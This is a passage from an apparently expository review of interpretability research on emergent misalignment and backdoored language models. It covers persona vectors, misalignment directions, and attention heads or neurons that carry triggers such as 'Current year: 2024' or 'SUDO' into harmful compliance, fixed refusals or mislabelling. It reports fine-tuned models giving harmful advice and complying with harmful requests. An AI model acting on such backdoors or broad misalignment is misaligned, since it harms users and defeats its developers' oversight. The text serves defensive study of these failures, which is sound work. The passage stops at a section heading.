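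The same sum explains the educational control. If the user asks for vulnerable code to show to a class, the helpful and malicious characters are equally likely to supply it, each with probability 0.2. The total is then 0.2 whatever the value of w, so training does not push w up.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this argument on GPT-4o. They steered the original model with latent #10, the toxic persona latent, and measured its loss on their advice datasets without training it further. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice, so the toxic persona does make bad advice easier to predict.

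However, training could also lower the loss by teaching the helpful character to write vulnerable code, which in the formula means raising p_helpful for those answers and leaving w unchanged. The argument is incomplete without a reason why training would raise w instead.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that whether fine-tuning amplifies a misalignment persona can depend on the training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, on the insecure-code data, once with low-rank (LoRA) adapters and once by updating every weight. After LoRA training, 3.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The average change in activations had a cosine similarity with the persona direction of +0.17 after training with a rank-1 adapter and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

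On Drake and Eberstadt's account, a small adapter can't easily learn exactly when to write insecure code, so amplifying the persona is the easiest way for it to lower the loss, whereas a full update has enough capacity to learn just the narrow task. The evidence is limited because the misalignment rates are low and the two methods used different learning rates. Full fine-tuning also produced broad misalignment in more than 20% of answers when the data was bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that both capacity and the distance between the training task and the persona in the model's representations matter. Their code result still shows that a model can learn from harmful examples without becoming broadly malicious, so some backdoors could involve no persona.

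### Persona vectors

Training a sparse autoencoder with millions of latents takes a lot of compute. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced a way to find character directions that needs less compute, and called these directions persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* and use it to find out how early the directions form.

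To compute a vector for evil, a researcher writes two opposing system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one asking the model to be evil and one asking it to be harmless. The model answers the same questions under both. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and an evil answer is to take the cash and return the wallet empty. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how well it expresses the intended character and how coherent it is, and the researcher discards answers that score too low. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at one layer:

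v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

For steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the vector to the model's own activations:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so c = 0.1 would mean a push one tenth as long as a typical activation.

A model that has only been pre-trained doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers replaced the prompts with a description of a man called Alex who intends to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with the wallet. They repeated this at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions. The first usable persona vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent answers.

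These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although they differed from the final directions. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pre-training, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. Chat training changed how strongly the model expressed each character. Expression of evil fell mainly during the stage in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

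This is good evidence that character directions can exist before a model is trained as an assistant, but the evidence is weakest for evil, the persona that matters most here. In Apertus-8B, the second model that Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied, evil vectors extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on the chat version. Even where steering works, its effect is limited. In one test on OLMo-3, it raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100.

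Persona vectors also provide a test of the loss argument. If fine-tuning strengthens the persona because that lowers the loss, then adding the persona vector during fine-tuning should remove most of the training pressure to strengthen it. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Chen and colleagues prevented models from acquiring unwanted traits by steering them towards those traits during training.

Drake and Eberstadt instead steered a model away from the persona while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, a result they repeated with three random seeds. Steering along random directions did not raise misalignment. They explain the rise as training compensating for the subtracted persona. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning pushes towards the persona whenever that makes the bad answers easier to produce.

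### The assistant character loses strength

Wang and colleagues focused on latents whose activity rose. In a December 2025 follow-up from OpenAI, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour used the same autoencoder to examine the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. Several of these repaired the misaligned models when he added them back. Most of the ten that worked best were active on answers to questions, explanations or practical advice.

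The latent that fell most, #−1, was also the best at repairing the models. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model Dupré la Tour tested, while restoring any of the other repairing latents increased incoherence. #−1 is the most active latent on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. He calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

Adding a toxic or sarcastic persona makes the original GPT-4o misaligned, but subtracting the assistant latents does so only to a limited extent. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of the behaviour and the assistant latents as protection against it. The success of the repair doesn't prove that losing the assistant latent helped cause the misalignment, because a strong push towards clear, practical advice might suppress almost any strange behaviour, whatever its cause.

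If both changes matter, the schematic formula needs another term. With v₁ for the malicious persona and v₂ for the assistant, it becomes

h(x) = h₀(x) + g(x) · (s₁v₁ − s₂v₂)

and a trigger could produce harm by raising the first, lowering the second, or both.

Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to represent different characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* calls this persona-model collapse and proposes that it happens alongside the shift towards darker characters. Some of the misbehaviour would then arise because the model's range of characters has become poorer and less distinct. Wang and colleagues repaired their models quickly, which is evidence against severe damage to the assistant character. But they measured misbehaviour after the repair, not how well the models could still play other characters.

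### Four open models and a million web documents

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so replication on open models is important. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. They improved on the earlier comparison by training a second copy of each model on good advice from the same field. Subtracting one copy's latent activity from the other's removes changes that come from training on that field in general and leaves those that come from the harmful advice.

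Most of the 200 latents that rose furthest had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like prompt structure or a particular token. Among the rest, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while those for refusal, empathy and assistant identity fell. Vetter and colleagues read the latents' descriptions, picked 126 promising ones by hand and used them to steer the well-behaved models. Of these, 25 caused coherent misalignment.

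| Model | Strongest latent, as labelled by Vetter and colleagues | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

In the two Gemma models, a single latent can cause more misalignment than fine-tuning did. In Llama and Qwen, a single latent causes less, so either fine-tuning uses several directions at once or the autoencoders capture the important direction poorly. The labels also vary a lot, and only the first clearly resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o.

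The researchers chose latents by their descriptions, so they needed to check whether random latents from the same pool would work as well. They steered three of the models with 50 random latents each, and the average misalignment rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked latents. Most of the hand-picked latents therefore had little effect, but the descriptions helped to find the few that mattered.

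In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that most strongly made a healthy model misaligned did not reliably fix the fine-tuned models when subtracted. A direction can evidently be enough to make a model misbehave even when its fine-tuned version misbehaves through a different mechanism. Restoring latents whose activation had fallen worked well in several cases, as it had in GPT-4o. In the medically trained Llama, adding back a latent for claims about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%.

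Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text that might have taught the models these characters. They ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each misalignment latent. Fictional villains, coercive control, and mocking or cynical commentary often ranked near the top. The ranking doesn't prove that such pages created the latents, because a document can activate a latent without having helped form it. The models' training data is also secret, so the researchers used an open collection of web pages instead.

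For three latents, the researchers turned the highest-ranking documents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human wording as far as possible. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. New pairs inspired by random documents reached only 4.0% in the same model at the same learning rate, so the content mattered as well as the format.

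Wang and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data barely activated latent #10, even when the data was vulnerable code. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a character from pre-training to the assistant's role, and that answers written in a model's own style do this efficiently. An assistant's answer written by a villain implies that the assistant is a villain, which a web page about a villain does not. The experiments don't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written wording, so this is one interpretation among several.

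### A subspace fixed in advance

Wang, Vetter and their colleagues used misaligned models to choose the latents they tested. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Nadaf instead took his directions from an unmodified chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He chose them before looking at any misaligned model and saved them to disk before testing whether they controlled emergent misalignment.

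The model wrote each answer once, under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the model on each answer twice, first with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one that described the speaker as careful. The answer was the same both times, so any difference in the activations must come from the description of the speaker. He did this in four fields, including code and sports, and for each field extracted the four directions that accounted for most of the difference. Each set of four directions spans a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

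Two such subspaces can be compared through the four angles between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones. Nadaf's persona subspaces for different fields had an average overlap of 0.513, more than 600 times the random level. The model evidently represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports adviser in partly the same way.

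Writing style gave even more overlap, which makes this result less impressive. When Nadaf contrasted styles instead of characters, the subspaces for different fields overlapped by 0.801. He argues that this is expected, because a formal tone looks much the same in any field, and that a better test is whether the persona directions are just style directions. He combined the fields into one shared persona subspace and one shared style subspace, and these overlapped by 0.182. About 82% of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace, but 0.182 is still over a hundred times the random level, so part of what he calls a persona is a way of writing.

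To test necessity, he fine-tuned the model on bad advice and removed the subspace from the residual stream at every step. For perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, the operation is

h ← h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂ − …

The intervention reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size only reduced it to 27.5%.

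To test whether the subspace alone could produce the broad misbehaviour, he added it to the original model, which had no harmful training. As he increased the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Directions that existed before the fine-tuning can produce the misbehaviour on their own, at a higher rate than the fine-tuning did.

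The random control in the removal test is weak, however. A few random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space carry little of the model's activity, so removing them should be harmless. The persona subspace may carry much more, and Nadaf did not compare it with a subspace that carries as much activity but is unrelated to character. The persona directions also overlap with the direction for the model's assistant character, so removing them might simply have changed the assistant. Nadaf ruled this out by making the removed directions perpendicular to the assistant direction, and misalignment still fell to 0.0%.

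Removing the subspace had less effect once the model was already misaligned, eliminating only about 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Drake and Eberstadt also found a partial effect when they removed a persona direction from a misaligned Qwen model, which cut its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%. So the subspace seems necessary for the disposition to form in the first model, but once formed, the disposition may also work through other mechanisms, or an intervention that late may be weaker.

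Nadaf also tried to stop training from writing the subspace into the weights by removing it from the updates to two types of weight matrix. Misalignment barely changed, at 26.6% with the restriction and 26.7% without it. In three published misaligned models, the persona component made up only about 0.3% of the total change in the weights. One interpretation is that fine-tuning leaves the persona directions largely unchanged and alters what activates them, much as a backdoor might attach a new trigger to an existing behaviour.

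Nadaf interprets his results as support for an inference account, in which the model treats bad answers as evidence about who is writing. The alternative is that broad misbehaviour is a side effect of changing directions in the model that happen to serve many tasks. His evidence from the start of training is mixed. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the first step on the same code with an educational request, as the inference account predicts. But ordinary chat data pushed it more strongly than insecure code did. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models. GPT-4o had shown the opposite pattern, which first led researchers to suspect a persona.

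All of this evidence comes from one researcher, Nadaf, and one 14-billion-parameter model. He fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters, the method that favoured the persona in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment. The subspace also comes from a model that had already been through chat training, so "pre-existing" here means older than the harmful fine-tuning, not necessarily as old as pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' early persona vectors make it plausible that the subspace originated in pre-training, but those vectors come from other models, and nobody has compared them with Nadaf's subspace. Nadaf says the most valuable experiment still to do is to extract the subspace from a base model.

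The removal also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model's score for giving bad advice in the training field fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required in advance that it fall by no more than 5 percentage points. The score is based on the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that improves the model's answers in general will also lower it. The bad advice in one field and the broad misbehaviour may also come from the same disposition. Or the model may have lost its ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still write a convincing villain in a story, which would help distinguish these explanations.

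## The case for dedicated machinery

Most of the evidence for personas comes from models that became broadly harmful. Someone who plants a backdoor instead wants a model that misbehaves when the trigger appears and otherwise behaves as it did before. Training for this might well create separate components whose only function is to produce the triggered behaviour.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) takes roughly this view, and concludes that backdoors run on small, specialised circuits separate from the model's general abilities. The rest of the case is reconstructed from experiments run for other purposes. In its strongest form, the case is that a model can learn a narrow harmful behaviour without any change of character, that deleting a tiny set of components stops a backdoor and leaves everything else working, and that some payloads are too arbitrary for any existing character to produce.

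### Narrow solutions exist

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked whether a model could learn to give bad advice in one field and stay well behaved everywhere else. Ordinary fine-tuning on the bad advice produced general misalignment, so they added a penalty to the loss. In outline:

loss = (loss on bad answers in the field) + λ · (KL divergence from the original model elsewhere)

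KL divergence measures how far two models' predictions differ, and λ sets how heavily training penalises the difference. With the penalty in place, the model learned the narrow task, and the researchers found a direction for it that differs from the direction for general misalignment. The general solution was still easier, reaching a lower loss on the training data and holding up better when the researchers perturbed it.

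Narrow solutions don't seem to arise by chance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss.

But "harder to learn" only means harder under a particular loss, and backdoor training uses a different one. A backdoored dataset contains clean examples as well as triggered ones, and the clean examples penalise any general change. The earlier mixture of a helpful and a malicious character shows how large this effect can be. There, raising the malicious weight w from 0.01 to 0.5 cut the loss on a vulnerable answer from 5.81 to 2.30. Now add clean examples with the probabilities reversed, so that the helpful character gives the good answer with probability 0.2 and the malicious one with probability 0.001.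 On these, the same increase in w raises the loss from 1.62 to 2.30. If one example in ten is bad, the average change in loss is

0.1 × (−3.51) + 0.9 × 0.68 = +0.26

so raising w everywhere makes the model worse at its training data. Raising w only on the bad examples changes the average by 0.1 × (−3.51) = −0.35. Once the data are mixed, a model that can tell the two kinds of example apart does better by staying narrow.

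Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. When the researchers gave the same questions a maritime setting, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time to a user who asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

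These results support only half of the case for dedicated machinery. The models misbehave only under narrow conditions, but their misbehaviour then extends to subjects missing from their training data, such as advice on making money after training on recipes for poisoned fish. This suggests that training added a new trigger for general behaviour the models could already produce. If the harmful behaviour also had its own machinery, the models would do only what they had been trained to do, even with the trigger present.

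The narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues forced is a better candidate for dedicated machinery. So is Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned Qwen model, which learned to write insecure code with almost no general misalignment. But even a narrow behaviour may reuse something the model already had. The web is full of quack medicine, so a model may have had a direction specifically for bad medical advice before fine-tuning. To show that a narrow payload is new, researchers would have to look for its direction in the original model and fail to find it.

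The persona evidence itself is also open to some doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but that this effect came largely from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also reports only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment. If that is right, some of what looks like a change of character may be a response to surface features of the data. This weakens the argument for reuse but gives little support to dedicated machinery, because such a response needs no special payload circuit either.

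### Attention heads that work as a switch

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads behind three backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model mislabel news stories when lines of old verse surrounded the text. Another made it answer any request with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" after the phrase "Current year: 2024", a trigger borrowed from the sleeper agents work. The third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

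To score a head, they averaged its output over triggered prompts and put that average into a run on a clean prompt. They then measured how much more likely the payload became:

score = P(payload | clean prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(payload | clean prompt)^(1/n)

The nth root turns the probability of the whole n-token payload into an average per token, so that long payloads don't score lower just for being long. Most heads scored close to zero. The highest-scoring head for the fixed refusal in Llama raised the per-token probability by about 20%.

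The researchers then set the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total, to zero. They also summed the average outputs of these heads to make a "backdoor vector", which they subtracted from the residual stream on triggered prompts or added on clean ones. The figures below give the percentage of prompts that produced the payload. Those for the vector come from the layer where it worked best.

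| Model and payload | Triggered | Triggered, 32 heads removed | Triggered, vector subtracted | Clean, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, wrong label | 100 | 10 | 2 | 48 |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100 | 70 | 5 | 66 |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 76 | 4 | 0 | 85 |
| Qwen, wrong label | 92 | 31 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100 | 91 | 25 | 48 |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 79 | 54 | 56 | 27 |

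Yu, Zhou and colleagues say that removing about 3% of attention heads cuts the trigger's success rate by over 90%, and they repeat the claim in the conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The claim holds in only two of the six cases. In Qwen, removing the heads barely affects the fixed refusal.

The vector is stronger evidence, since vectors made from random heads had little effect. But it behaves like a link to the payload rather than the payload itself. It works best in early and middle layers and does almost nothing after layer 27, and the researchers compare it to a switch. If the vector contained the payload, it should still push the output toward it near the end of the network.

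The harmful-compliance backdoor supports the same conclusion. A chat model that can write a harmful answer after an ordinary jailbreak already has the skill, so the backdoor only has to bypass the refusal. In Llama, adding the vector while the model processes a harmful request without the trigger bypasses the refusal 85% of the time. These heads seem to compute the gate g in the schematic formula and write the result to the residual stream, where later components turn it into behaviour.

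Two other experiments also place the new part at the start of the route. *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, a few heads concentrate their attention on the trigger words, which does not happen in clean models. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, made individual heads spread their attention evenly over the text, which removes a head's selectivity but still lets information through. Doing this to a single head in the most important layers cut the success rate by 38% to 60%.

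That is far more concentrated than in the Gaperon models, where no head accounted for more than about 3% of the French trigger's effect. The difference might arise because the Gaperon models learned their triggers in pre-training, while the models in *Backdoor Attribution* learned theirs from 100 poisoned examples. Lin and colleagues also found that different backdoors in one model use common pathways, so even the recognition stage may be partly shared between triggers.

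### What SafeSeek cuts out

Heads are large components, and the payload might be in the MLPs, which *Backdoor Attribution* did not remove. *SafeSeek* searches at a finer scale. It treats each single output of a weight matrix as a neuron and gives it a mask, a number that training can adjust:

m = sigmoid(z), and the neuron stays if m > 0.5

The search looks for two subsets of the model at once, adjusting all the z's together by gradient descent on 100 examples. The clean subset has to answer normally with or without the trigger. The backdoor subset has to produce the payload on triggered prompts and behave differently from the original model on clean ones. A further penalty increases when the two subsets share neurons or the backdoor subset grows.

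Yu, Fu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using backdoors that trigger a fixed refusal, a jailbreak or mislabelling. For the refusal backdoor in Llama, the clean subset leaves out only 0.42% of the neurons, yet the backdoor's success rate falls from 100% to 0% on the kind of data used in training and to 0.4% on other data. Accuracy falls from 72.5% to 72.0% on a school mathematics test and from 68.8% to 67.2% on a test of general knowledge. The model's answers to triggered prompts also become normal again, judging by how many words they share with reference answers.

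The method works less well on the mislabelling backdoor, which is triggered by a poetic style instead of a fixed string. Llama still gives the wrong label on 15% of triggered inputs from the training data and 30% of those from another news source. A style trigger is harder to remove than a phrase, perhaps because the model recognises poetry anyway.

This is much stronger evidence than the head removals that some small part of the network is necessary for the backdoor. Yu, Fu and colleagues go further and call the backdoor circuit orthogonal to normal abilities, but this is inconsistent with their own measurements. For the refusal in Llama, the backdoor subset keeps 1.7% of the neurons, and its overlap with the clean subset is 1.70% of the neurons, so nearly all of the backdoor circuit lies inside the part of the model that behaves normally. The same is true of Qwen, where the figures are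 6.8% and 6.75%. The overlap, which the researchers point out is small, is about as large as it could be given the size of the circuit.

The neurons whose removal stops the backdoor barely overlap with the neurons that are enough to run it. The backdoor may have several routes through the model, or the search may have assembled a route that the full model does not normally use, since choosing among so many masks is a form of training. Running the same search on a model with no backdoor would help to distinguish these explanations. If that search also found a subset that produces the payload on cue, then finding such a subset in the backdoored model would be very weak evidence of how the backdoor normally works.

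A small circuit isn't necessarily new or part of a backdoor, because many behaviours, old or new, depend on a small number of components. Yu, Fu and colleagues ran a similar search on ordinary chat models and found that removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons made Llama, which had no planted backdoor, comply with 96.9% of harmful requests, up from 0.8%. The box-tracking circuit that Prakash and colleagues found was also small.

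Stopping a behaviour by removing parts of a model does not show that those parts implement it. Cutting the wire to a doorbell stops it from ringing, though the bell is undamaged. To find out whether the payload is gone, researchers have to try to elicit it another way. After removing the circuit for the jailbreak backdoor, for instance, they could try unrelated jailbreaks on the same harmful requests. If the model complies as readily as it did before the backdoor training, they have removed the trigger's link to the payload but not the payload itself. If the payload had its own circuit and nothing else in the model could produce it, no method should elicit it.

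### Payloads that no persona predicts

A persona can explain why a model becomes deceitful or cruel, but not why it produces one particular string. For example, a trigger might make a coding assistant import a software package with a certain made-up name. A malicious character might well add a harmful package, but malice doesn't determine the package's name. The model must have learned the name in the backdoor training, and some part of its weights must now store it.

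This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it applies to very little information. A random string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes

10 × log₂(128,000) ≈ 170 bits

or about 21 bytes. The rest of the payload is work that a coding model can already do: writing valid code, putting the import in the right place, making the program look harmless. Stored content and the skill of producing it are different things, and only the content has to be new.

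The fixed refusal is a natural test because it combines a particular sentence with refusing, which every chat model can do. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, repeated the head removals and the vector subtraction from *Backdoor Attribution*. *Backdoor Attribution* had counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence. The replication also used a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused.

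On new prompts, removing 32 heads from Llama reduced the exact refusal sentence to about 65% of answers, close to the original result, but the model still refused about 99% of the time. In 58 of 256 answers, it just used a variation on "We are sorry." Subtracting the vector at layer 20, which looked best by the original measure, led Llama to reply "Sorry. I can not help with that." to 69.5% of the prompts. At layer 11, the exact refusal sentence was more common than at layer 20, but the model also gave about ten times as many good answers.

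So an intervention can damage the stored sentence without removing the model's tendency to refuse when the trigger is present. The wording and the refusal are at least partly separate inside the model, as one would expect if the backdoor had connected "Current year: 2024" to an existing refusal mechanism and added a preference for one sentence. The evidence isn't clean, because setting heads to zero also did general damage. Both models began to refuse some harmless requests that had no trigger.

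It also helps explain why the fixed refusal survived head removal better than the other payloads in *Backdoor Attribution*. If safety training had already given these chat models several ways to reach a refusal, a trigger could still cause one through whichever ways remained. *SafeSeek*, which could also remove MLP neurons, restored normal answers, though with a different trigger and newer models.

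Refusal is an easy case for the reuse view because chat training teaches it thoroughly. A meaningless string would be a harder test. If a trigger makes a model print twenty random characters, there is no existing disposition for the trigger to connect to, and most of the payload is stored content, although the model can already copy and write out strings. Dedicated machinery is most plausible for payloads like this, but these matter least for judging whether a model has become malicious.

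### A new switch for an old behaviour

All this fits the middle case, in which the recognition and routing are new but the payload is old, apart from any arbitrary content. The Gaperon backdoor fits too. The language probes of Kulumba and colleagues missed a signal in the middle layers that may be part of the new routing.

The three positions lead to different predictions. None of the researchers states them in this form, so the table is a reconstruction.

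| Test | Dedicated machinery | New switch, old payload | Reuse throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the parts that training changed | The trigger stops working, and the model can no longer produce the payload by any other route | The trigger stops working, but other prompts can still bring out the payload | The trigger stops working only if ordinary behaviour that uses the same parts suffers too |
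| Leakage beyond the trigger | Similar cues may set the behaviour off, but it stays close to the training examples | Similar cues may set it off, and it then spreads to things the training never showed | The same spread, and cues the model already treated as related set it off as well |
| Transfer between models | Neither the detector nor the payload direction from one model works in another | The payload direction works in other models, but the detector doesn't | Both work, as far as the models had them in common before training |

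The main weakness of most ablation experiments is that they delete parts of the model outright. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used a gentler method on three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They replaced the contributions of five attention heads with those from the original model, which undoes the effect of fine-tuning on those heads without deleting them. In the model trained on risky financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads from the same layers had no such effect. In the medical model, they fell less, from 38.9% to 22.9%. These figures rest on only nine prompts, and the models have no trigger. Still, the results show that undoing a change in a few places can remove much of a broad disposition, which fits the idea that fine-tuning alters the routing and leaves the payload unchanged.

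Leakage is some evidence against a dedicated payload. The fish-recipe model misbehaved in ways that its training data never showed. Triggers also leak. In the LessWrong replication, the backdoored model reportedly also reacted to inputs related in meaning to the trigger, so the detector was probably not a simple match for the string "Current year: 2024". Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the activations on test and training prompts more similarly when those activations overlapped more, which may help explain how leakage spreads. They could also use the original model's activations to predict how aligned the fine-tuned model would be on a given question, which would be surprising if the misbehaviour depended only on new parts.

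Testing for leakage can mislead, though, when a payload has only one possible form. A backdoor that prints a fixed sentence would show no leakage whether it used dedicated machinery or reused existing skills and personas. The test is useful only for payloads such as insecure code or bad advice, which a broader character might also produce.

Transfer is the hardest evidence to interpret. Haseeb and Tahir found that heads from one misaligned model could partly substitute for the same heads in another. But researchers dispute how far separately trained models converge, and Haseeb and Tahir's models all start from the same Qwen weights. Two adapters trained from the same weights on similar tasks could develop interchangeable parts even if those parts were new. A payload direction from a model without any harmful fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

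## Whether separately trained misaligned models share a direction and components

If fine-tuning mostly connects new cues to payloads that a model already has, models trained on different bad data should end up with similar payloads. For example, a model that learned to give dangerous medical advice and one that learned to give reckless financial advice would both draw on the same bad character. The two models should then share similar directions, and perhaps use the same attention heads. If each training run built its own payload, there would be less reason to expect a match.

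Neither result would be conclusive. As with Haseeb and Tahir's interchangeable heads, models that start from the same weights could resemble each other even in new parts. Two models that both reuse old parts could still differ if the original model had several bad characters and each dataset strengthened a different one.

### Very small adapters and a direction that transfers

Much of this research uses model organisms from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner, Soligo and colleagues. They fine-tuned open models separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The smallest version of their set-up, which *An Emergent Mirage* copies, trains a single rank-1 adapter. In the copy, the adapter changes the output of a weight matrix by

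change = 256 · (a · z) · b

Here z is the matrix's input, and a and b are the two lists of numbers that training adjusts. For any text, the adapter can only add a multiple of b, and a · z sets that multiple. In the schematic formula, a · z is the gate and b is the direction, although a · z can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. One fixed direction can't encode separate instructions for crime, medicine and politics, so the rest of the model must supply the detail.

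In another 2025 paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked whether separately trained misaligned models share a direction. They calculated the direction as a difference between average activations, much like a persona vector. In Haseeb and Tahir's version of the method, the fine-tuned model reads one misaligned and one aligned answer to each of 50 prompts. The direction, v, is the average difference between the model's activations on the two answers, scaled to length 1.

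Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarises findings by Soligo and colleagues. The misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers, while random directions would typically have similarities within about 0.014 of zero. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced misalignment by 90% in one and 78% in the other.

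These reductions are larger than the cosine similarity would suggest. If two directions of length 1 have a similarity of c, removing one from the other leaves a remainder of length √(1 − c²), which is 0.6 when c is 0.8. So the ablation may have left much of each model's own direction in place. Perhaps the behaviour appears only when a model's activation along its direction is strong enough, or perhaps the component that the directions share causes it.

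Nadaf reports that the rank-1 adapter writes in a different direction from the averaged one, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. Removing the averaged direction from the adapter's update cut misalignment only from 17% to 13%. The changes in activations became more alike in later layers, reaching a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. This suggests that the adapter adds a signal which later layers turn into the common direction. Those layers still have their original weights, so the adapter seems to trigger behaviour the model could already produce more than it adds new behaviour.

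Soligo and colleagues obtained the direction from models that were already misaligned, so its presence in the original model is an inference, which they offer as a hypothesis. They also allow that the full representation may have more than one dimension. Nadaf extracted his persona subspace before any fine-tuning, so it is more direct evidence of what the original model contains.

Nadaf also checked whether any adapter would produce a similar shift in the same model. He used an index to measure how closely the activation shifts of the three published advice models align. They scored 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. A stricter test would use adapters trained on good advice, because those would also share the effects of learning to give advice.

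Training in one field also affected answers in another. Training on bad financial advice raised the model's log-probability margin in favour of misaligned answers to medical questions by 51, while training on bad medical advice raised the financial margin by only 11. Nadaf then spread a fixed amount of bad data over four fields, which should be especially effective at causing misalignment if training on each field strengthens the same thing. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for models trained on one field, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

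### Three attention heads in three models

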